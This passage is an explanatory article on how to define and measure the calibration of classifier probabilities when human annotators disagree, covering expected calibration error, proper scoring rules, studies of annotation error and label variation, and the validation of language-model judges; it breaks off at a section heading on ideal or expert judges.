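# Calibration when there is no gold label: what a model's probabilities should match when human judges disagree

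## What is calibration, and why does it need a correct answer?

A forecaster or a model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. Meteorologists developed the idea, and machine-learning researchers adopted it to test whether users can trust a classifier's stated confidence. The test requires a known correct answer for each case. But people now use classifiers for many tasks where human judgements vary and there may be no correct answer, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, which emotion a sentence expresses or whether an answer is helpful.

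Suppose ten annotators (people who assign labels to items) read a comment under a news article, and six call it toxic. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The probability of "toxic" that a good model should give depends on what the probability refers to, even when the comment and the opinions about it stay the same. If it refers to the share of people who would call the comment toxic, 0.6 is the natural estimate. If it refers to the chance that the dataset lists the comment as toxic, it should be close to 1, because six votes out of ten are a majority. It could also refer to the chance that a new panel of ten would cast at least six "toxic" votes. If 60% of all potential annotators consider the comment toxic, the binomial formula gives 0.63 for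 that chance, while the chance of a "toxic" majority on a panel of a thousand is practically 1.

### From votes to labels

A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 0.4 for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic" into probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and logits of 3 and 0 into 0.95 and 0.05. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Softmax guarantees that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1, but not that they match any frequency in the world. Whether they match depends largely on training, which requires labels.

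Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017, released about 1.8 million comments for research. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, had each comment rated by ten annotators, and some by more than a hundred. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), the dataset stores the fraction of annotators who marked each comment as toxic. This fraction is a soft label. It estimates the judgement distribution, which is the share of a stated population of annotators that would choose each label.

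Most classifiers and most tests of them use something cruder, a gold label, which is a single label per item that everybody treats as correct. It is usually the majority label, the one that most of the item's annotators chose. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020) applies a typical rule to the Civil Comments data, under which a share of 0.5 or more becomes "toxic" and anything lower "not toxic". A sneer at books written by women, with a share of 0.83, becomes "toxic". The comment with six votes out of ten would get the same label, which no longer shows that their shares differed.

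In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) trained models on both majority labels and vote shares for the same comments. They collected at least ten judgements on each of about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, asking whether the comment contained a personal attack. If seven of ten annotators saw an attack, the majority label was (0, 1) and the vote-share label was (0.3, 0.7). They argued that such a comment may have no single true class, and that the choice of label changes what a model's output means. For a model trained on vote shares, an output of 0.7 is a prediction that 70% of annotators would see an attack, while for one trained on majority labels it is the probability that most annotators would. We have to decide which of these the output represents before we can check whether it is calibrated.

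### Definitions of calibration

Let $X$ be an item drawn at random, $Y$ its correct label, $f(X)$ the model's vector of probabilities and $\hat{Y}$ the class to which the model gives the highest one. The most common definition, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made standard for neural networks, is confidence calibration:

$$\Pr\big(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \max_k f_k(X) = p\big) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

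Among 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be correct. Classwise calibration imposes a similar condition on each class $k$ separately, whether or not the model predicts that class:

$$\Pr\big(Y = k \mid f_k(X) = q\big) = q \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } q$$

Multi-class calibration is the strictest of the three, since it conditions on the whole vector:

$$\Pr\big(Y = k \mid f(X) = \mathbf{q}\big) = q_k \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } \mathbf{q}$$

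If a model gives each of ten items the probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), one item should belong to the first class, two to the second and seven to the third.

Even with two classes, a model can meet one definition and fail another. Say a model labels 100 comments "toxic" and another 100 "not toxic", always with confidence 0.7. If 60 of the first group are toxic and 80 of the second are not, the model is right 70% of the time, so it is confidence-calibrated. Yet it overstates the probability of "toxic" in both groups, giving 0.7 where the true rate is 60% and 0.3 where the true rate is 20%. With more classes, the difference can matter for safety. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes two models that give the same top probability to "no creature" for the same road scene, but divide the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". A self-driving car might need to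 act differently on the two outputs, but confidence calibration treats them as equal.

All three formulas contain $Y$, the correct answer. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) write it as $Y^*$ in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* to show that in practice it is the class with the most votes. They also point out the underlying assumption that every prediction is either right or wrong. Treating the majority class as the correct answer is harmless when annotators agree, but when they split, even a model whose probabilities exactly match the vote shares is measured as miscalibrated.

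### Expected calibration error by hand

No finite test set contains enough predictions at each exact confidence level to check these equations directly. The usual workaround is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

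$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here are ten invented predictions about ten comments, in two groups, one with confidence up to 0.75 and one above it.

| Confidence of each prediction | Mean confidence | Matches the gold label | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65 | 0.60 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.90 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

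The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.233 = 0.20. The model is underconfident in the lower group and overconfident in the upper one. If all ten predictions are put in a single group, these errors partly cancel. Mean confidence is then 0.78 and accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE drops to 0.08. ECE is often criticized for depending on how the predictions are grouped.

The fourth column depends on how the annotators voted. Suppose the comment with six "toxic" votes is one of the two with confidence 0.60, and the model predicted "toxic", which counts as correct. If two of those six annotators had voted the other way, the gold label would be "not toxic", accuracy in the lower group would be 0.50, and the ECE would be 0.18. The model would look slightly better calibrated even though its outputs were the same.

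Guo and colleagues made calibration a standard topic in deep learning with a finding based on ECE, using 15 groups. Research from 2005 had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.85% for LeNet, an older five-layer design, and 16.53% for a ResNet with 110 layers. The deeper network was more accurate, but its confidence was well above its accuracy. Their explanation was that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. Dividing all the logits by one fitted number, a correction called temperature scaling, reduced the ResNet's ECE to 1.26%. These results are about the networks of 2017, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*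 (2021) reopened the question.

### Proper scoring rules and resolution

ECE is an average over groups, so it cannot grade a single forecast as scoring rules can. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) sought a way to grade weather forecasters that would not tempt them to misstate their beliefs. In its modern two-class form, the Brier score of a probability $p$ is $(p - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The other common choice, the logarithmic score, is $-\log p$ if the event happens and $-\log(1-p)$ if it does not. Lower scores are better for both.

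Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the event has probability $q$, the expected score of announcing $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and this is smallest at $p = q$. With $q = 0.6$, announcing 0.6 costs 0.24 on average, 0.9 costs 0.33 and 1 costs 0.40. The logarithmic score (with natural logarithms) gives 0.67 for announcing 0.6, 0.98 for 0.9 and infinity for 1. Plain absolute error, $|p - y|$, is not proper: its expected value is 0.48 at an honest 0.6 and 0.40 at 1, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit John McCarthy, better known for the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of the general concept,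 in 1956.

Two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) analyses a comparison of solar-flare forecasts in which the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the agency's logarithmic score was infinite, because at least once it had given probability zero to what then happened. Choosing between the scores therefore involves judging how bad such a mistake is.

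Scoring rules also show that a perfectly calibrated forecast can be uninformative. Brier worked through ten actual rain forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster with no skill at telling one day from another could have said 30% every time and been perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but that forecast wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella on a given day. The Brier score is lower, and therefore better, for the actual forecasts (0.095) than for the constant one (0.21). Brier's own figures, 0.19 and 0.42, are twice as large because he added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain".

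The missing quality is resolution, the degree to which predictions separate items whose outcomes differ. If $n_k$ of $N$ items receive the forecast $p_k$, and the event happens in a fraction $\bar{y}_k$ of those and in a fraction $\bar{y}$ of all items, the mean Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

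If 30 of 100 comments carry the gold label "toxic", a model that gives every comment 0.3 has no miscalibration and no resolution, and scores 0.21. Another model gives 0.6 to 40 comments, of which 24 are toxic, and 0.1 to the other 60, of which 6 are toxic. It is just as well calibrated, but its resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, so it scores 0.15. The forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert point out that miscalibration can be corrected afterwards by replacing each forecast probability with the frequency observed when it was given, but that this can't add resolution, which requires knowing more about the individual case.

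### Rain and toxicity

The scoring rules contain $y$, just as the definitions of calibration contain $Y$. This is not a problem for rain. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid described a forecaster who each day announces a probability of rain for the next day and learns the outcome before making the following forecast. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days that got a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other probability. Dawid proved that forecasters whose beliefs obey the laws of probability must expect to be well calibrated. He found this troubling, since they would have to keep expecting it however bad their record. He also remarked that this approach makes it unnecessary to ask for the "true" probability of rain on a given day, because the forecasts are compared with whether it rained.

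A meteorologist sees only one outcome for a given day and never observes its probability. With toxicity, a researcher can show the same comment to a hundred or a thousand people and estimate the share who call it toxic as precisely as the budget allows. More votes give a better estimate of the 0.6, but neither they nor any later event can settle whether the six annotators who called the comment toxic were right or the four who did not.

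Jigsaw's definition mentions an event, someone leaving the discussion, which a website could record. But the annotators didn't record departures. They read isolated comments and gave their impressions. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) also questions the assumed link between toxicity and leaving, because in one experiment, removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. The same remark can drive one reader away and draw another in, so a log of departures would yield another rate for each comment, and someone would still have to decide what rate makes a comment toxic.

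Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, gives comments a score from 0 to 1 that looks like a probability, but nobody has fixed what it should match. Researchers have used the score in hundreds of papers. Hartmann and colleagues find that it doesn't correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or how many annotators agree. Jigsaw normalised the score on a dataset that was half toxic, whereas only about 8% of the Civil Comments data is labelled toxic. Even if a score of 0.8 were perfectly calibrated on the balanced dataset, Bayes' rule implies that only about 26% of comments with that score would be labelled toxic in a collection like Civil Comments. That percentage would still depend on gold labels derived from annotators' votes.

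## Why do careful annotators disagree, and how much of it is error?

Four of the ten annotators in the earlier example did not call the comment toxic. One may have clicked the wrong button, another may have taken the comment for a joke, and the other two may have thought it was fair criticism. The vote share is 0.6 whatever their reasons, but a model that matches it exactly also reproduces any misclick. Anyone who uses vote shares as a calibration target needs to estimate how much of the disagreement is error.

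### Sources of disagreement

Some disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes. In natural language inference (NLI), annotators read a premise and decide whether a second statement, the hypothesis, is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In an example from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the premise says that the Jesuits in Asia made little effort to convert local people, and the hypothesis says that they helped to convert them. All four annotators chose "contradiction", but one of them also entered "entailment", explaining that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence has a speaker, so the explanation probably belonged to another item. The same annotator rejected the explanation at least a month later.

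Vague instructions cause disagreement even among annotators who make no mistakes. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity mentions rude comments, but two annotators who understand a comment in the same way may differ on whether a swear word aimed at nobody is rude. Sometimes the instructions are clear but the item is ambiguous. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gives the example of a person who answers the question "Everything ok?" with "I'm just mad at my agent", which could mean yes or no. In other cases, the annotators lack a fact that would settle the matter. They may have to guess whether a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels shows a cat or a dog, when a sharper one would make it clear.

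More information does not resolve disagreement when annotators want different things. In one dataset analysed in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), annotators compared two replies to a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply said there were none, and the other listed some. Annotators could understand both replies and still disagree about which was better. Such differences in values sometimes correlate with annotators' social backgrounds.

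Plank introduced the term human label variation for plausible differences between annotations, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, add that better training, clearer guidelines and a better interface can reduce errors, but genuine ambiguity and subjectivity remain. Error and variation can be hard to tell apart. An annotator who misreads clear guidelines has made an error, but when annotators read vague guidelines differently, it is hard to call either reading wrong.

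The votes on a single item may contain both error and variation. Annotators can make slips on any task, and they disagree even on tasks that look objective, such as labeling parts of speech. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that it is partly circular to treat disagreement about cats and dogs as error and disagreement about toxicity as opinion. People take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, and then cite the subjectivity to explain the disagreement.

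Slips change vote shares in a predictable way. Suppose each annotator has a probability $e$ of accidentally giving the opposite of the intended answer. If a share $p$ of annotators really consider a comment toxic, the expected share of "toxic" votes is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

With $e = 0.05$, a share of 0.60 becomes 0.59, which hardly matters, but a share of 1 becomes 0.95. Random slips change the share most on items that everybody would agree on. A model that gave such an item a probability of 0.99 would be nearly right about people's opinions but would look overconfident compared with the votes.

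### What more votes can show

If slips were the only cause of disagreement, collecting many votes would normally produce one clear winner and few votes for anything else. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowd workers rate each of nearly 500 NLI items on a slider instead of choosing one of three labels. The disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings and when they varied how much context the workers saw. According to Plank, they found plausible variation in at least 20% of their data.

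Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected even more votes per item in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* Their dataset, ChaosNLI, contains 100 new annotations for each of more than 3,000 items from existing datasets. On one item, 72 people chose "entailment", 25 "neutral" and 3 "contradiction". Weber-Genzel and colleagues report that the variation persisted for most of the items after the additional votes.

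The researchers chose these items because the original annotators had not clearly agreed on them, so ChaosNLI cannot show how common disagreement is in ordinary NLI data. If 15% of a dataset met the selection rule, and the most popular label got 65% of the votes on those items and 95% on the rest, its average share across the whole dataset would be 0.15 × 0.65 + 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.91, well above the 65% seen in the selected items. Similarly, a model that matches human judgements badly on ChaosNLI may match them well on most items that people encounter.

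The selection is also imprecise, because the original datasets had only about five votes per item. Suppose, as a simplification, that only items with a three-to-two split were admitted. If people in general are divided 60 to 40 on an item, five of them will agree by at least four to one 42% of the time, and the item will be excluded. If people are divided 90 to 10, the item will still be admitted 8% of the time. ChaosNLI therefore probably includes some fairly clear items, and the excluded data probably includes some contested ones.

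CIFAR-10H does not have this problem. *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset, which has about 51 human judgements for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats, dogs and ships. Because nobody selected the images for disagreement, the dataset gives a fair picture of how often people disagree about such photographs, and on most of them they hardly disagree. Results from CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI can therefore differ simply because CIFAR-10H consists mostly of easy cases and ChaosNLI mostly of hard ones.

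The standard error of a vote share of 0.6 falls from about 0.15 with ten votes to 0.07 with 51 and 0.05 with 100. But even with 100 votes, we can't tell from the counts alone why annotators chose a label. The three people who chose "contradiction" in the ChaosNLI example may have seen something the others missed, or they may have been careless.

### Asking annotators to review their labels

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to find out why annotators disagree by asking them to explain their labels. Four annotators trained in computational linguistics labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label per item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each choice, producing 1,933 explanations. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reuses the data to test a statistical model of labelling error, notes that this design has the advantage of recording what people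 were thinking as they labelled, rather than a justification they came up with later.

At least a month later, each annotator read all the explanations with names removed, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepted their own explanation. By this test, "contradiction" was an error on the item with the 72–25–3 split.

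The test can be stricter than the other annotators' judgement. In one item, the premise is that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for preprints (advertising inserts printed in advance), and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars, but later rejected this explanation, which two of the other three annotators accepted. Whether the label counts as an error or as legitimate variation therefore depends on whether we use its author's judgement or that of most of the other annotators.

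On the whole, however, colleagues were harsher. The researchers also counted which explanations at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The rejection rates depend heavily on who judges and on what one counts:

| What one counts | Total | Rejected by the author | Rejected by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 11% | 17% |
| Different labels per item | 878 | 15% | 27% |
| Items | 500 | 38% | 52% |

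The 15% in the middle row (129 of 878 labels) uses the definition of an error given above. The 38% in the bottom row (188 items) must use a looser definition, since 129 erroneous labels can affect at most 129 items. It probably includes items where an annotator rejected one explanation for a label but the label survived because of another explanation.

The counts allow a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement is error, which none of these percentages measures directly. One label per item would have made 500 labels, so 378 of the 878 are extra. Annotators' rejections of their own labels can account for at most 129 of these, or about a third, and their peers' rejections for at most 236, or 62%. If annotators are the best judges of their own mistakes, most of the variation on these items was genuine. The estimate is for four trained people and for items that were already contested, and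 it could be wrong in either direction. Annotators may repeat a mistake, or give up a reasonable view because they have seen that nobody shares it.

Deleting labels with small vote shares from a judgement distribution is likely to remove more opinions than mistakes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether rare votes are mistakes by ranking the 878 labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers had chosen each one. Among the 100 least-chosen labels, 35 were errors, compared with the 15 expected by chance. For each of the other 65, an annotator who had given the label still defended it. GPT-4, which was also given the explanations, did better, with 46 errors among the 100 labels it scored as most doubtful. Ranking by the other annotators' approvals gave 47.

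### Does discussion remove disagreement?

Agreement rose after annotators learned each other's reasons in the review. Weber-Genzel and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 after annotators removed the labels they no longer accepted. Keeping only the labels that peers accepted raised it to 0.69, but some of that increase is automatic, because the rule removes views that most of the other annotators reject, even sincere ones.

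These annotators could not discuss their disagreements. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) let crowd workers discuss theirs on one fairly objective task and one subjective task. Discussion made the answers more accurate but settled only some of the cases. Whether it settled a case depended on how strongly the workers disagreed at first and why, and on how much and how well they discussed it.

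Discussion can correct a slip or supply a missing fact, but it helps less when someone simply prefers another answer. Agreement after a discussion doesn't prove that the disagreement was an error, because people also give in to a confident speaker or a majority. Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed the names from the explanations to limit such effects. Discussion can also change what the votes measure. If a website wants to predict how its readers will react to a comment, the relevant readers are people who have seen it once and haven't discussed it.

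### Disagreement about which answer is better

Chatbots learn partly from preference data, in which annotators judge two replies to the same request. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind two such datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators per pair said which reply they preferred and by how much. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each reply separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between the scores as the preference. Annotators preferred different replies in 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and in 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference.

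The published version of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back. Leaving them out makes annotators look more unanimous than they are, which is the opposite effect to that of ChaosNLI's filter.

The researchers read 100 of the disputed pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause, several of which could apply to the same pair. The most common was the length of the replies, which played a part in 38% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift, and the replies were 356 and 53 words long. Unclear requests played a part in 20% and 22%, respectively. When a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a type of database), one reply described the server's strengths and the other displayed a command prompt. Three of the researchers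 then independently classified another 50 pairs from each dataset, and they too agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreement therefore reflects individual preferences rather than annotator error. Xu and colleagues cite the study to claim that fewer than 25% of the cases are pure annotation error. Zhang and colleagues did not measure that figure, which appears to be 100% minus 75%, and their scheme has no category for annotators' own mistakes. Their "errors" category, which applies to 14% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, covers mistakes in the chatbots' replies, such as invented facts, that some annotators missed or considered less serious than others did.

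Another weakness is that the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the replies, without asking the annotators. Two replies can differ greatly in length and still get opposite votes because somebody clicked the wrong one. The study makes it plausible that error is a minor cause of disagreement about helpfulness, but measuring the percentage would require something like the review in VariErr.

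### How the question shapes the votes

Part of the gap between 39% and 24% may come from how the two projects asked for preferences, since comparing two replies is a different task from scoring each one separately. But the requests and the annotators also differed, so the datasets can't show how much the question format matters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies one aspect of that format, the usual rule that an annotator must pick exactly one answer, which it calls forced choice. It compares forced choice with an instruction to select every answer that could reasonably apply.

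They break the observed votes down into three parts. Each annotator considers one or more answers reasonable, and these form the annotator's response set. A slip may then replace that set with a different one. Finally, an annotator whose set contains several answers has to choose one of them. In matrix form, the vote shares for an item are

$$\mathbf{O} = \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{E}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}^*$$

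where $\boldsymbol{\theta}^*$ lists the share of annotators with each response set, $\mathbf{E}$ contains the probabilities of slipping from one set to another, and $\mathbf{F}$ the probabilities of choosing each answer from a given set.

Suppose 30% of annotators think that only "toxic" is a reasonable label for our comment, 30% think that only "not toxic" is, and 40% would accept either. Nobody makes a slip, and three quarters of the people who would accept either choose "toxic". Then

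$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 \\ 0.3 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and we get the familiar six votes out of ten. If only a quarter of the undecided group choose "toxic", perhaps because the instructions advise caution, the share drops to 0.4. The majority label changes to "not toxic", although nobody has changed their mind about the comment. Slips matter much less here. If one annotator in ten slips at random into one of the other two response sets, the original share of 0.6 falls only to 0.5975. In their simulations, Guerdan and colleagues likewise found that forced choice did more harm than slips when they used votes to compare models.

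Votes for a single label do not generally show which labels each annotator finds reasonable. If 60% of annotators vote "toxic" on a comment, it may be that 60% accept only "toxic" and 40% accept only "not toxic". The same result could come from a population in which 30% accept only "toxic", 30% accept only "not toxic" and 40% accept both, if three quarters of those who accept both vote "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without slips, forced-choice votes determine these response sets only if the task is fully specified, so that no annotator finds more than one answer reasonable. Otherwise, one has to ask annotators for every answer they find reasonable. In the second population, 70% would then include "toxic" and 70% would include "not toxic", and these shares need not add up to 1. A model that gives the comment 0.6 matches the answers to "which label fits best?", while one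 that gives it 0.7 matches the answers to "could this reasonably be called toxic?"

The difference has practical consequences when developers use a language model as a judge, meaning that it rates the output of other AI systems in place of people. They normally validate the judge by checking how well its ratings agree with human forced-choice votes. Here are two invented judges, with each model's percentages taken from repeated answers about the same comment:

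| | Only "toxic" reasonable | Only "not toxic" reasonable | Both reasonable | Picks "toxic" if forced | Includes "toxic" if free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Model A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |

Model A's interpretation of the comment matches people's exactly, but its output is usually "not toxic" when both labels seem reasonable. Model B never rates both labels as reasonable. Standard validation ranks model B higher because its forced choices match the human votes. If a website hides every comment that at least 65% of people would consider it reasonable to call toxic, only model A gives the right decision about this one.

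Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals with nine commercial language models and 11 real rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and the factual consistency of summaries. The models differed widely in how they chose between reasonable answers. The researchers then picked judges by various measures of agreement, and tested how well those judges filtered texts and estimated how common a property was. The judges picked by standard validation did up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets. That figure depends partly on assumptions about people, because the existing datasets contained only forced-choice votes and the researchers had to simulate the human response sets. They varied the simulated tendency to accept a second answer over the range they had observed in the models.

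They recommend removing the ambiguity where possible, for instance by adding a defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Where that is impossible, developers don't have to collect all their ratings again. In the experiments, asking both questions about 100 items was enough to estimate how people choose between reasonable answers, and judges picked with that estimate were almost as good as those picked with complete response sets.

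## What could "correct" mean when there is no gold label?

Annotators still disagree about some comments after they have corrected their slips and received clearer instructions. Before we can judge whether a model's probability for such a comment is right, we have to say what would make the label "toxic" correct. Philosophers have long asked the same question about beauty, taste and vague words. Their answers, and those of dataset builders, fall into six groups. In each group, the probability refers to a different event, so six "toxic" votes out of ten can support very different numbers. The table also shows the results for 60 "toxic" votes out of 100.

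| What makes "toxic" correct | What the probability is about | 6 of 10 votes | 60 of 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden fact | The comment really is toxic | 0.845 | Almost 1 |
| The majority of the annotators | Most of them said "toxic" | 1 | 1 |
| The majority of the population | Most people would say "toxic" | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Ideal or expert judges | These judges would say "toxic" | Depends on the judges | Depends on the judges |
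| A written rule | The rule covers the comment | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| A person's own perspective | The comment is toxic from that perspective | Near 1 for six people, near 0 for four | Near 1 for 60 people, near 0 for 40 |
| Nothing beyond the responses | The next annotator will say "toxic" | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |

### A hidden fact

If a comment either is or isn't toxic whatever anyone thinks, annotators are like imperfect thermometers. Suppose that the two possibilities are equally likely before anybody votes, that each annotator is right 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. Each "toxic" vote then multiplies the odds of "toxic" by 0.7/0.3, and each "not toxic" vote divides them by the same number. After six votes against four, the odds are

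$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{6-4} \approx 5.44, \qquad \Pr(\text{toxic}) = \frac{5.44}{6.44} \approx 0.845$$

The votes affect the odds only through the difference between the two counts. With 60 votes against 40, the exponent is 20 and the odds are about 23 million to one, although the share of "toxic" votes is still 60%. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only 8% of comments are toxic, as in the Civil Comments data, six "toxic" votes out of ten give a probability of 0.32.

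On many subjects, people treat disagreement as a sign of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes two students, Janice and Danny, who are equally good at maths. When their answers to a problem differ, Janice is right 40% of the time, Danny is right 40%, and both are wrong the other 20%. If Danny learns that Janice got a different answer, he has good reason to doubt his own. This makes sense because the problem has a correct answer, and the entry deliberately leaves matters of taste aside.

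A short argument seems to show that every question has such an answer. The comment is either toxic or not, and whichever it is, that is a fact, so one group of annotators is wrong. The philosopher Timothy Williamson accepts this reasoning for vague words such as "rich" and "bald", which he thinks have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover.

Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, finds Williamson's view impossible to believe. If we know everything about Joe's income, assets and debts and about the economy he lives in, and still cannot say whether he is rich, Williamson's view implies that there is a further fact, which an omniscient god would know. Field contrasts borderline wealth with the interior of a black hole, where things happen that nobody outside can observe. In Joe's case, he thinks, there is nothing left to be ignorant of. The same seems true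 of a comment if the annotators know its context, what its author meant and how readers reacted, and still disagree about whether to call it toxic.

The votes themselves can also count against the thermometer model. If annotators are right 70% of the time, a hundred of them should split about 70 to 30 on a toxic comment, and a result of 60 or fewer "toxic" votes has a probability of only 2%. A defender can reply that this comment is unusually hard and that annotators are right about it only 60% of the time. But the same reply is available for any split, so it makes the hidden fact very difficult to test. (Estimating annotators' reliability without an answer key is a statistical problem of its own.)

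### What the majority says

We can avoid relying on hidden facts by defining the majority label as correct, which gives our comment a probability of 1. Anyone can check the result, and the method settles every case except ties without requiring a definition of toxicity. It is also fair in one respect, since each annotator's vote counts equally.

Usually, though, we care about what most people think, not just these ten. If we start by treating every share of people who would say "toxic" as equally likely, six "toxic" votes out of ten give a probability of 0.73 that most people would say "toxic", and 60 out of 100 give 0.98. As with the hidden fact, more votes at the same share raise the probability. But here we could find the answer by asking everyone.

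In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates raises a classic objection to this kind of definition. He asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Similarly, is the comment toxic because most people call it toxic, or do they call it toxic because of something in it? Annotators seem to do the latter. They look for insults and threats and do not try to guess how others will vote. If the vote made the comment toxic, the majority could never be wrong, and a dissenter who pointed out that the others had missed a joke would be mistaken by definition.

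Majority votes can also contradict each other. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity combines two conditions, roughly that a comment is rude and that it is likely to drive someone away. Suppose Ann thinks a comment meets both conditions, Ben finds it rude but doubts that anyone would leave, and Carla finds it civil and reasonable but expects people to leave. Each condition has a two-to-one majority, but only Ann thinks the comment is toxic. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise in courts with several judges. The correct label depends on whether we take a vote on toxicity itself or on each condition.

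### Ideal or expert judges

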